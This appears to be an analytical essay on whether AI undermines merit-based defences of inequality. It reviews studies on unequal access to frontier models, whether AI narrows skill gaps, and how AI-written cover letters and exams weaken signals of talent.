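Humlum and Vestergaard also told a randomly chosen group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them, but this didn't change their use of it. The researchers conclude that frictions such as the employer's rules were holding workers back. The experiment shows that ignorance of the time savings wasn't the main obstacle, but workers who disliked the tool would have reacted the same way.

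Employers have since become keener on chatbots. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), which drew on surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in late 2023 and 2024, found that employers' investments in chatbots raised use and narrowed the differences in use between demographic groups. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reported that most employers in the affected occupations had started chatbot initiatives.

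RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of that research, reports that in 2024 employers encouraged 43% of workers to use chatbots, allowed another 21% to use them and forbade 6%. Among workers whose employers did nothing, 41% used chatbots, compared with 93% of those whose employers encouraged them and supplied tools and training. Part of this difference may arise because employers promote chatbots where they are most useful, but the difference is large enough that permission and training probably matter a good deal.

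In a broader survey of Danish employees, Ipsos' *The uneven transition* (2026) found that almost half had AI tools from their employer, but only one in five used AI daily. Half had no clear idea how their employer expected them to use it. Providing employees with AI tools evidently doesn't give them all the same effective access.

### Models that money can't buy

Rick's parents can pay for any plan on sale, but the strongest systems may not be on sale. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing the model's hacking ability. It gave them access so that they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In July, Axios reported that Mythos was still available only to a few trusted organisations, and that OpenAI had first offered its Sol model to chosen partners before releasing it more widely.

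For most work, the selected organisations were ahead for about two months, until Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use in June. They may have kept their lead in security research, because Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, and these are most likely to apply there. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but found the practical gain in discovering them unclear.

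Staff at AI companies may have a longer head start in using the best systems. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than those the public could use, and that employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A programmer at either company who works with such a model would have an advantage that no outside rival could buy.

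A company may be right to give a dangerous model only to certain organisations for safety reasons, but this doesn't make the people who work there more deserving. If Ruth wins a contract over Paul because her employer has access to the model and his doesn't, he can accept the restriction and still deny that she earned that part of her success.

Governments can also change who has access. According to Axios, US export controls took Fable offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June. *Agentic Inequality* suggests that such interruptions do the most harm to people who depend heavily on their agents because they have few alternatives. A large firm could move its work to another supplier or its own staff, while a freelancer who has built her business around one model might miss a deadline. The paper also raises the possibility that countries will sell weaker versions of their agents abroad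 than they use at home.

### A falling price and a moving frontier

The best argument against worrying about unequal access is that AI quickly becomes cheap. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop that was much faster than the average. The best models with downloadable weights, which anyone can copy and run, are only months behind the leading commercial ones. Hundreds of millions of people also use AI for free.

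But the price of a fixed level can collapse while the distance to the best system stays the same. Suppose that whenever a new best system appears it costs $100 a month, and that the price of matching it then falls 13-fold a year. Ruth can afford $100 and Paul $10. Paul has to wait until the price has fallen tenfold:

waiting time = log(10) / log(13) ≈ 0.9 years, or about 11 months

By then Ruth has moved on to something newer. Paul is always 11 months behind her, however cheap the older systems become.

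How much the 11-month gap matters depends on how fast the best systems improve. According to METR's recent measurements, the length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that continues, Ruth's system can handle tasks about 6.5 times as long as Paul's system can. The table starts from invented task lengths with that ratio, measured in hours of skilled human work.

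| | Ruth's system | Paul's system | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 26 hours | 4 hours | 22 hours |
| In one year | 208 hours | 32 hours | 176 hours |
| In two years | 1,664 hours | 256 hours | 1,408 hours |

In a year, Paul will have a better system than Ruth has today, but the gap in hours between the longest tasks their systems can do will be wider than it is now. If no task in their job takes more than 30 hours, Ruth's advantage will have disappeared, because both systems will be able to do every task. *Agentic Inequality* suggests this may happen, with a "good-enough" tier covering most basic uses while the most expensive systems stay ahead. But if Ruth and Paul are bidding against each other for ever larger projects, Paul will keep losing.

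Paul's disadvantage could turn out smaller or larger than these assumptions imply. If progress at the frontier slows, an 11-month wait will leave him less far behind. If each new best system costs more than the last, his wait will grow, though doubling the launch price would add only about three months. The calculation also leaves out skill and permission, which don't become easier to get as fast as prices fall. Downloadable weights don't remove these obstacles either, since the user still needs computers and engineers to run them.

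So far, businesses seem to think the best models are worth paying for. Kharazian reports that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in a month, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's top models accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than the month before. The top 1% of firms spent 9% more per employee that month. If they paid average prices, they bought about 38% more tokens. Engineering teams did most of the spending, however, and Kharazian expects customer service to manage with cheaper models. How far a model falls short of the best probably matters much more to Ruth and Paul if they write software than if they answer customers' questions.

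Wheeler warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone won't close the divide in access to AI. The waiting-time model gives one reason this could be true even if prices fall very fast.

Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, is more concerned about the wait. He fears a "tokenocracy", in which justice, opportunity and political power go to whoever has the largest AI budget. In his hypothetical case, Maria owns a taqueria in Texas. Her landlord, insurer and biggest competitor all use AI against her, while her free chatbot stops after five exchanges. Small businesses like hers may get better AI when costs come down, but hers could have closed by then. Frazier proposes a publicly funded minimum allowance of tokens for everyone.

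Frazier also describes a study in which law professors preferred AI-generated answers to complex legal questions over their colleagues' answers 75% of the time. He uses it to show what people without lawyers are missing. The study could equally support optimism about access, because a model that good at law may cost very little in a year or two. Maria needs only a good model to understand her lease, but she needs the newest one to outmanoeuvre a landlord who has it himself.

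Frazier's token floor would also solve only part of the problem he describes. He observes that people who represent themselves in court are unsure whether and how they may use AI, and more tokens wouldn't resolve that uncertainty. His comparison with rural electrification doesn't quite fit either. According to Axios, nearly 90% of American urban homes had electricity in 1930, but only about 10% of farms did. Once a farm was connected, though, its electricity was as good as a city's, whereas Maria could have her tokens and still be 11 months behind.

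### Social advantage or choice

*Agentic Inequality* points out that some people could use agents but decide not to, for ethical or practical reasons. Since a merit-based defence has to neutralise only social advantage, we need some way to tell the two apart. For any two people with different access, these questions should help:

1. Does the difference affect the thing being rewarded? If the cheaper system does the job equally well, there is no advantage to explain.
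2. Could the person with less have had the same access? If the supplier doesn't serve her country or her employer forbids the system, she didn't choose to go without it.
3. What would it have cost her, in money and time, compared with what it cost the other person? An option that takes 2% of one income and 40% of another is not equally open to both.
4. Did she know enough to decide? Someone who has had no training may reject AI without having a fair idea of what it could do for her.
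5. Would she still have turned it down if she had had the other person's money, permission and training? If so, the difference is her choice.
6. Who paid for the person with more? If it was his parents or his employer, he has a social advantage. If he paid out of his wages, we have to ask how he came to earn them.

| Case | Could the person with less have had the same? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
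| Rick's parents buy him the best AI, which Paul can't afford | No | Social advantage |
| Ruth's employer has early access to a restricted model and Paul's doesn't | No | Social advantage |
| Paul could afford a $100 plan but prefers television subscriptions | Yes | Choice |
| Pam's employer offers tools and training, and she refuses on ethical grounds | Yes | Choice |
| Pam's employer allows AI but offers no training, and she never tries it | Partly | Probably both |

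When the answer is "both", the Danish figures suggest a rough way to divide the difference. In workplaces where the employer did nothing, 59% of workers didn't use chatbots, compared with 7% where the employer provided encouragement, tools and training. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 52 of the 59 percentage points depended on the employer, and at most 7 reflected workers who wouldn't have used a chatbot anyway. The groups probably differed in other ways, and some of the 93% who used chatbots with this support may have done so only because their managers wanted them to. But if someone says that Pam chose not to use AI, it is reasonable to ask how many of her colleagues would have made the same choice if their employer had offered this support.

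## Who gains when everyone has the same AI

The four-worker example assumes that less talented people gain more from the same AI, so the talented pair's lead shrinks once everyone has it. If the same AI helped talented people more, universal access would leave Pam further behind Ruth than if nobody had AI. Researchers have tested the assumption by giving the same system to people of different skill or schooling. Most of these experiments support it, but some found the reverse.

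### Three studies from 2026

The most direct test of schooling comes from Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* In late 2025, they gave 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 an email from an imaginary boss about a problem in a business, such as a cafeteria. Participants had to read a short report and reply with a diagnosis and a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers compared people who had completed more than half of a university or other postsecondary course with people who had finished high school but not got that far.

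The table gives average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out scores are. Zero is the average score of the less educated group without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 | |

AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated people, and less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. The remaining gap of 0.14 was not statistically significant, and the true gap may be smaller or larger. Only 13% of the less educated and 21% of the more educated reached the top band with AI, so the task was not so easy that everyone got full marks.

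These are differences between averages, so we can infer little from them about any one person. Assuming scores were equally spread out in both groups, schooling accounted for only about 7% of the variation between individuals even without AI.

Judging by the chat logs, a gap might remain because the two groups used the AI differently. Both sent almost three messages on average and asked for help with about 61% of the task. But the more educated gave more detailed instructions and organised the conversation better, while the less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to paste in the AI's whole answer unchanged.

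Anand and Idan (2026) found in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* that this skill at working with AI mattered more than ordinary academic ability. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models. In the exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%.

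How much students gained from ChatGPT depended on how well they could write precise prompts, check the answers and refine them, which Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence. Neither their grades nor their scores on an earlier test made a significant difference. Students who knew little about the subject gained the most if they had this competence, and much less if they didn't.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The comparison covers only students who finished, and twenty dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with nine from the group with it. The sample is also small enough that grades could matter somewhat without the effect reaching statistical significance. Anand and Idan describe their measure of AI skill inconsistently, first as a self-assessment and later as inferred from behaviour. That skill also correlated at 0.46 with scores on the earlier test,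 so it is not entirely separate from knowing the subject.

Anand and Idan also gave some beginners a roadmap of which topics to study and in what order. These students averaged 45%, compared with 38% for beginners who had ChatGPT without the roadmap, and those with the least AI skill seemed to benefit most. Both results are only weakly significant. Requiring a fourth hour of study each day made no difference.

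Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied a first-year economics course at a British university that went further and removed the need to prompt the AI. In the second half of the course, students received AI-made podcasts, study guides and answers to common questions. The lecturer produced these from course documents with Google's NotebookLM, and a tutor whom the students knew checked everything before release.

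Dang and Nguyen compared marks for the two halves of the exam with the previous year's, when neither half had such materials, rather than running a randomised trial. Each year had 85 students, and each half of the exam was worth 50 marks. The average for the second half rose by 0.73 marks while that for the first half fell by 1.61, so the second half did 2.34 marks better than expected if both halves had changed equally. Most of that difference comes from the fall in the first half, which students may have neglected because the second half had better materials.

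About three-quarters of the 2.34-mark gain came from the weakest fifth of students. The share of marks below 60%, an important boundary for British degrees, was 24.7 percentage points lower than expected, but the materials had no significant effect on higher marks. When Dang and Nguyen removed the five weakest students of the earlier year, the average effect was no longer significant, but the effect at the 60% boundary still was. The materials probably helped students near the bottom, but the checking may not be the reason, because any good new study guide might have done the same.

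### Earlier evidence of levelling

Well before these studies, economists had found that AI helps weaker workers most. In the best-known case, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer support agents as a software company gradually introduced an AI assistant. According to Imas's (2026) review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the agents resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained 30 to 35%, while the most skilled gained very little and in some cases did slightly worse work.

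The assistant was trained on successful agents' conversations, so it gave novices their methods. Part of the novices' apparent improvement was therefore their best colleagues' skill, which no longer gave those colleagues an advantage.

Two other early experiments had similar results. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks such as press releases. Those with ChatGPT worked faster and wrote better, and the weaker writers gained most. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 with 758 management consultants. On tasks that the model could do well, it raised the quality of work by about 43% for the weaker half and 17% for the stronger half.

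A more recent experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba found that AI can make the best workers worse. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes how a random group of customer-service agents, all in their first year, got an AI assistant. Access to the assistant raised the weakest fifth's customer ratings by an estimated 0.81 points on a five-point scale and lowered the strongest fifth's by 0.28. The weakest used it in 39% of their chats and the strongest in 18%.

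These estimates probably exaggerate the levelling. The researchers ranked agents by their ratings in the previous four weeks, and people at the bottom of such a ranking tend to recover somewhat anyway, because some were just unlucky. The average rating of the weakest agents with AI rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, almost exactly the estimated effect. If the estimate is right, these agents would hardly have recovered without AI, which would be surprising.

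The assistant also changed how customers felt more than whether they got help. On average, customers were just as likely as before to come back within three days. The AI didn't change the company rules that limited what agents could offer. Someone who thinks people deserve pay for their contribution would have to decide whether making a customer happier without solving their problem counts as a contribution.

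### When the same advice widens the gap

In Kenya, Otis and colleagues got the opposite result. They recruited 640 owners of small businesses, such as farms, restaurants and clothing shops, and gave half of them a GPT-4 assistant that offered business advice over WhatsApp. The others got standard training guides. Columbia Business School reports that the AI made already struggling businesses do nearly 10% worse, while those doing well gained more than 15%.

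The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. Struggling owners tended to follow generic suggestions, like cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which could cost them money without solving their real problem. Successful owners chose suggestions that suited their business. The abstract of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* says only that the high performers "may have benefited", and the researchers couldn't rule out an average effect of zero.

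Chess learners are another exception. Riedl and Bogert found that access to AI helped strong players more than weak ones (cited in Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues, 2025, *Equalizer or amplifier?*).

AI can also worsen the work of people of any skill if they trust it on a task it can't do well. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave their consultants one problem that was beyond GPT-4, and those who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it correctly than those who worked without it.

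Dang and Nguyen attribute the conflicting results to the "judgement burden", the expertise and effort needed to tell good AI output from bad. Weaker users have the least of this expertise, so they gain most when somebody else has already done the judging. In customer support, the developers did it by training the assistant on successful agents' conversations. In the economics course, the tutor did it, but the Kenyan owners had to judge the output themselves.

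The explanation is plausible, but Dang and Nguyen didn't test it, since no group of students got the same materials unchecked. The Argentine experiment doesn't necessarily contradict it, even though the gap narrowed when participants had to judge the AI's answers themselves. The assistant had the whole report and the task needed no outside knowledge, so its answers were probably good enough that judging them mattered less. A Kenyan shopkeeper's assistant, by contrast, had only the information she gave it about her shop.

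The size of the effect also depends on how we measure the gap. The table applies the percentage gains from three of the experiments to our four workers. It is only an illustration, because the experiments measured different things (issues resolved, quality of work and business performance).

| Pattern of gains | Ruth and Paul | Rick and Pam | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 100 | 60 | 40 |
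| The example's assumption | 130 | 115 | 15 |
| Customer support (weaker +30%, stronger unchanged) | 100 | 78 | 22 |
| Consulting (weaker +43%, stronger +17%) | 117 | 86 | 31 |
| Kenyan businesses (weaker −10%, stronger +15%) | 115 | 54 | 61 |

The consulting result closes less than a quarter of the gap in units, although the percentages suggest strong levelling. A 43% gain on 60 adds about 26 units, while a 17% gain on 100 adds 17. The gap narrows more in the example than in any of these three results, but less than in the Argentine experiment, since closing three-quarters of the gap would leave only 10 units.

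### After the AI is gone

The comparisons so far have mostly been between people who were using the AI. A worker's ability without it may have improved much less, or even declined.

Dang and Nguyen summarise a study by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school mathematics students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better on practice problems but worse in the exam, when they no longer had it. A version that withheld answers largely avoided the harm. Imas describes a similar experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. AI saved its users only about two minutes, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. Engineers who left everything to the AI did badly on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain things did well.

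Using the AI did not make the Argentine participants worse at working without it. As soon as they had finished the task, they answered questions about it without the AI. The less educated did 0.17 standard deviations better if they had used it earlier, and the more educated did about as well either way. The gap between the two groups was 0.30 among people who had never had the AI and 0.20 among those who had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So most of the levelling disappeared along with the AI, as assumed in the four-worker example. The questions were also about the problem they had just worked on, so the result is better evidence of what people remembered than of any lasting skill.

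Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, show how completely an AI agent can hide differences in skill. They tested 54 computer science students on their knowledge of web programming, then asked them to build a web page for a game like noughts and crosses. All the students had help from GPT-4.1, some through an agent that edited their code directly and the others through a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples.

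Students who knew more beforehand built better web pages with the chatbot. Nearly everyone did well with the agent, and prior knowledge made no significant difference. But when students answered questions about the code they had just submitted, those who had used the agent did much worse than those who had used the chatbot, and students with more prior knowledge did better whichever system they had used.

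The students then had to add features to their pages without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better on average, but only because they started with better code. Among students whose first pages were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Someone who only has to deliver a page once may not care about this, but most software needs changing later.

### What newer agents change

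Most of these experiments used GPT-4 or GPT-4.1. The best systems of late 2026 can do much longer and harder tasks, but there is less evidence on these newer systems, and most of it is not experimental.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand and judged whether the session had succeeded. By the strictest measure, which required hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28 to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, while others did so 5 to 7% of the time.

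Being a programmer mattered much less. People in software jobs succeeded by the strict standard in 34% of their sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. The expertise that mattered was knowledge of the problem. An accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce counted as an expert even if she had never written any Python.

These figures measure how often people succeed with an agent, but not how much the agent helps them. A novice who succeeds 15% of the time might have had no chance without it, while an expert might have succeeded anyway. Claude also judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so it may have rated some people as novices because their sessions went badly. Still, the gap between novices and everyone else is large, and Anthropic found it when comparing work of similar kind and value.

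Skill in programming may not have lost its value either. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 students built software only by describing what they wanted to an AI. Students who wrote better did better, as did those who knew more computer science. Knowledge of computer science still predicted performance after controlling for general cognitive ability, though this is a correlation and doesn't prove that the knowledge itself helped.

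Research on professional programmers is even less settled. Cruces and colleagues cite three experiments with 4,867 developers, in which the less experienced gained most. They also cite an analysis by Daniotti and colleagues of more than 160,000 developers, in which the benefits went mainly to the experienced. Imas describes a 2025 experiment by METR in which AI made 16 experienced developers 19% slower, but they were using the tools of early 2025, so the result may no longer hold.

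The exact numbers in the older studies are probably out of date, since they depended on what one model could do. For example, a 2026 model might well solve the problem on which GPT-4 misled the consultants, and then the weaker consultants would probably gain from using it. But people will also give newer models harder tasks, some of which those models will get wrong. The Kenyan result may last longer, because the advice, though not necessarily false, was unsuitable for some businesses, and the owners had to work out which parts of it to follow. A better assistant could ask more questions about the business, but the owner would still have to know the answers.

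Better AI won't necessarily mean more levelling, either. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, model workers who can do each task themselves or hand it to a machine. In many of their cases, inequality falls and then rises as the machine improves. The effect depends on how good the machine is compared with the workers, and on whether people who are good at one task are also good at the others.

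For example, suppose the job consists of analysis and dealing with clients, and the AI can only do the analysis. Ruth makes 70 units from analysis and 30 from clients, while Pam makes 20 and 40, so their totals are still 100 and 60. Each leaves the analysis to the AI whenever the AI does it better than she does.

| Units the AI makes from analysis | Ruth | Pam | Ruth's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
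| No AI | 70 + 30 = 100 | 20 + 40 = 60 | 40 |
| 50 | 70 + 30 = 100 | 50 + 40 = 90 | 10 |
| 60 | 70 + 30 = 100 | 60 + 40 = 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 + 30 = 130 | 100 + 40 = 140 | −10 |

A mediocre AI helps only Pam. Once it is better than Ruth at analysis too, they differ only in their skill with clients, and Pam comes out ahead. If Ruth had been better at both parts of the job, the gap would have shrunk without reversing. An experiment that stopped at the second row would correctly find levelling but would not show that Ruth later falls behind.

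### Schooling and ability when computers arrived

The Argentine study compared people by education, but the four workers differ in talent. Education and talent are easy to confuse because people with more talent often get more schooling, but the difference matters to a meritocrat who accepts natural advantages and wants to neutralise social ones.

Computers had opposite effects on the productivity gaps by education and by cognitive ability, according to research by Ichino, Rustichini and Zanella that Bigoni and colleagues summarise. They used data on white people born in Britain between 1940 and 1984. The oldest group had worked mostly without computers, and the youngest had used them throughout their careers. Between these groups, university graduates became more productive relative to people who had only finished school, at both high and low levels of cognitive ability. But among people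 with the same education, the productivity gap between high and low ability narrowed, especially among graduates in jobs that required thinking and little routine. Graduates with low cognitive ability had the largest increase in lifetime earnings.

Our meritocrat would want the opposite. Cognitive ability, the advantage she accepts, came to matter less, while a degree, which depends partly on family background, came to matter more. She could reply that people also get degrees through effort and ability, so not all of the growing premium for a degree was a social advantage. Cognitive ability isn't purely inborn either, since adults' test scores also reflect their upbringing.

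Bigoni and colleagues warn that much else changed in Britain over those decades, so computers may not have caused all of this. They also see no guarantee that AI will have the same effects. In the Argentine experiment, AI narrowed the gap between people with more and less education instead of widening it. But that experiment lasted about twenty minutes and everyone did the same task. Computers changed which jobs people did over whole careers, and a degree may have got people into the jobs where computers were most useful.

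The Argentine researchers also didn't compare people of equal ability, so we can't tell whether AI made up for missing schooling or for lower ability. If it made up for missing schooling, it reduced a social advantage, which should please every meritocrat. If it made up for lower ability, it reduced a natural advantage, and talented people lost some of the reward that some meritocrats think they deserve.

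### What levelling does to talent as a defence

If AI shrinks the effect of talent, talent explains less of the inequality that remains. Suppose that without AI, talent is worth 40 units of output and family connections are worth 20, because they bring in better clients. A talented worker without connections then produces 20 units more than a less talented worker with them. Once everyone has the best AI, talent is worth only 15 units, and the worker with connections produces 5 more.

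Unequal access can't explain the result in this case, because everyone has the same AI. If half the workers have talent, half have connections and the two are unrelated, giving everyone the AI cuts talent's share of the inequality in output, measured by variance, from 80% to 36%. Total variance also falls by more than two-thirds, so a defender of merit has less inequality to justify, but she can attribute a smaller share of it to talent. If a single promotion goes to whoever produces most, having connections now beats having talent.

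She would welcome the result more if effort took over from talent, since a hard-working Pam could then outproduce a lazy Ruth. But the Argentine data suggest that AI may weaken the effect of effort too. Among participants who asked the AI for a lot of help, those who spent less time on the task scored as well as those who spent more. On the later questions, which they answered without the AI, those who had spent longer averaged 0.73 and the others averaged 0.07. The comparison isn't conclusive, because time is a rough measure of effort and participants chose how long to spend. But an employer who saw only the finished emails would have had no way to reward the people who had worked harder.

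Skill at working with AI is the other obvious candidate to replace talent. It belongs to the person, can be improved through practice, and seems to help people get more from the same system. These are good reasons to count it as a merit, but how far it justifies a higher income depends on how the person acquired it. In Argentina, the more educated participants gave the AI better instructions and were somewhat more likely to have used AI before, so the skill may partly come from schooling. In Texas, a roadmap seemed to make up for some of what people lacked in this skill. A worker who missed out on a promotion because nobody had given her an hour's guidance could fairly say that the person who got it was better trained rather than more deserving.

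We can't tell from these experiments whether AI will make incomes more equal. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that they give everyone the same task, whereas in a law firm the juniors draft memos and the partners look after clients. If AI helps most with the work of people who are already well paid, gaps between jobs could widen while gaps within each job narrow. The experiments also leave out workers whom AI replaces. Outside experiments, people choose whether to use AI, and Imas reports in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that those who do are mostly higher-skilled and better paid. If Ruth uses AI and Pam doesn't, Pam misses the benefit even if AI would have helped her most.

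## Do exams, hiring and pay still track merit

In the four-worker example, everyone can see who produces what. Real schools and employers usually can't, so they judge people by grades, letters, interviews and past results. A merit-based defence of inequality requires these methods to identify merit accurately and pay to reflect it. AI can cause either condition to fail, whether or not everyone has access to it.

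### What a grade measures

Suppose that the four workers take an exam and that their marks match their output in the original example.

| How the exam handles AI | Ruth | Paul | Rick | Pam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bans it, and everyone complies | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Bans it, but Rick uses it undetected | 100 | 100 | 115 | 60 |
| Lets students bring their own | 130 | 100 | 115 | 60 |
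| Gives everyone the same AI | 130 | 130 | 115 | 115 |

If a ban on AI works, the marks measure what each student can do alone. If it fails, they partly measure willingness to cheat, and Rick comes top, ahead of Ruth, who has the same AI but obeys the rule. Bans on AI in homework are hard to enforce because detection tools are unreliable, as Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) point out in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. If students are allowed to use their own AI, the marks partly measure what their families can pay for, and Rick beats Paul.

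Bigoni and colleagues argue that schools should rank students by what they can do with AI, and that this matters even more if AI changes the order of students and not just the gaps between them. Employers want people who are productive with AI and know when to question it, so a ranking of unaided ability is less useful to them.

If AI narrows the gaps between people without changing their order, an exam without AI may be a better guide even to how well they will work with it. Suppose Paul is 40 marks better than Pam without AI and 15 marks better with it, and that luck adds or subtracts about 15 marks (one standard deviation) from each person's score in either kind of exam. Pam would then outscore Paul about 3% of the time without AI and about 24% of the time with it. An employer looking for the person who works better with AI should hire Paul, and the exam without AI is more likely to identify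 him.

If AI changes how candidates rank, for example because Pam is better at directing it, employers will find out only if the exam allows AI. The new ranking may not last, though, because using next year's system well may take different skills.

The exam's time limit could matter too. Bigoni and colleagues expect AI to help stronger students more when time is short, because asking good questions and checking the answers takes time and ability. They expect weaker students to catch up when there is plenty of time. They propose an experiment with three groups, one without AI, one with AI and a strict time limit, and one with AI and unlimited time. If they are right, a university could widen or narrow the gap between Paul and Pam by changing the time limit, and it isn't obvious which limit would show their real merit.

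An exam taken with AI might also fail to reward study. In the Argentine experiment by Cruces and colleagues, effort made little difference to the scores of heavy AI users.

In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, De Fine Licht (2025) criticises the view that universities have a moral duty to ban or heavily restrict students' use of AI. Most of the article is about energy, labour conditions and privacy, but De Fine Licht also argues that bans hurt vulnerable students, because those with little money, little time or a weak academic background are more likely to use AI secretly and less able to afford licensed tools that protect their data. A ban can also leave a university's students behind those at universities that embrace AI. De Fine Licht would prefer universities to provide licensed tools and guidance, and to test students under supervision when they are meant to write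 or code well themselves.

This is a good argument against bans that nobody can enforce, but not against supervised exams. In a note, de Fine Licht adds that arguments about the digital divide can be dealt with in the same way as the others. That seems too quick, because one of the article's main replies to the environmental argument is that a single university's policy makes practically no difference to the climate. This reply doesn't carry over to inequality among a university's own students, which its policy can change a lot. If the university allows AI and buys everyone the same system, Paul gets 130 marks instead of 100.

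### When a good letter costs nothing

Employers often judge applicants by things they don't value for their own sake, such as cover letters or portfolios of unpaid work. Economists call these signals. In a theory that goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work, employers can infer ability from a signal if able people can produce it more easily than others.

Suppose Ruth and Paul need an hour to write a letter tailored to a job, while Rick and Pam need three hours because they understand the job less well. If looking talented is worth two hours' work to each of the four, only Ruth and Paul will write one. The employer can then tell who is talented, even if the job involves no writing.

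AI cuts the time needed to write a tailored letter to a minute. If only Ruth and Rick have it, three people send tailored letters and two of them are talented, so the chance that a tailored letter comes from a talented worker falls from 100% to 67%. Paul's letter is the same as before, but it helps him less because Rick's looks just like it. If everyone has AI, all four send tailored letters and the chance is 50%, which the employer could have guessed without reading any. Equal access treats the applicants more equally, but Paul can no longer use his letter to show that he is more talented than Rick.

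Letters lost much of their value in this way on Freelancer.com, a large online market for short jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. Each application consisted of a price and a short letter. They had a language model grade about 1.6 million of the letters on nine criteria, with extra weight on whether the writer had engaged with the particular job. A letter nearly identical to another by the same worker got no marks for tailoring. They measured effort by the time between a worker opening the job post and applying.

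Before ChatGPT, improving a cover letter by one standard deviation helped an applicant as much as cutting their price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Workers who spent longer on their applications wrote better letters and were more likely to do the job well if they got it. From late March 2024, letters were better on average, but the same improvement was worth about $15. When workers used the job platform's own AI tool, the letters that scored best had taken the least time. Good letters no longer predicted that a worker would complete the job successfully.

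To estimate how this affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market using data from before ChatGPT, then simulated it without the letters. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to charge more, so they lose out when employers can't see their ability. Ratings and other visible facts don't help much, because they explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. The simulation assumes that letters reveal nothing, so these figures probably overstate what has happened so far. The simulated employers lost almost nothing, because the weaker workers they hired charged less. Employers may have little reason, then, to pay for a better test, even though the most able workers need one.

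Cui and colleagues studied the same platform in 2023, when access was unequal. In April that year, Freelancer.com launched a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter at one click, but only for members on plans that cost at least $8.95 a month. Employers couldn't see who had it. Access raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, though they say this estimate is not robust. Letters improved most among workers whose earlier ones had been less tailored.

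The effect on letters in general was much larger. After the launch, the correlation between a letter's tailoring and the chance of a reply fell by 52%, including for letters that workers wrote without the tool. So people who didn't pay for the tool also gained less from tailoring their letters, as Paul does in the example. GPT-4, released a month earlier, may have contributed to the fall.

Employers instead relied more on reputation. The correlation between their replies and workers' scores for past work rose by 22%. A record of good work is probably better evidence of merit than a letter, but newcomers can't build that record until somebody hires them.

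Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or in wages, whereas wages fall by 5% in the simulation. But they followed the market for only five months after the launch, and letters had not lost all their value. Overall hiring could also have stayed the same while more of the jobs went to less able people.

### Interviews and work tests

AI can also help employers to recognise merit. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) ran an experiment in which either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed 70,000 applicants for real jobs. Human recruiters then evaluated all the interviews and decided whom to hire. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications that the researchers assigned directly to one type of interviewer or the other, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

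Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and those hired were no less productive. The AI's interviews were more consistent and brought out more information relevant to hiring. If the firm could hire more people without losing productivity, its human interviewers had probably been missing some good applicants.

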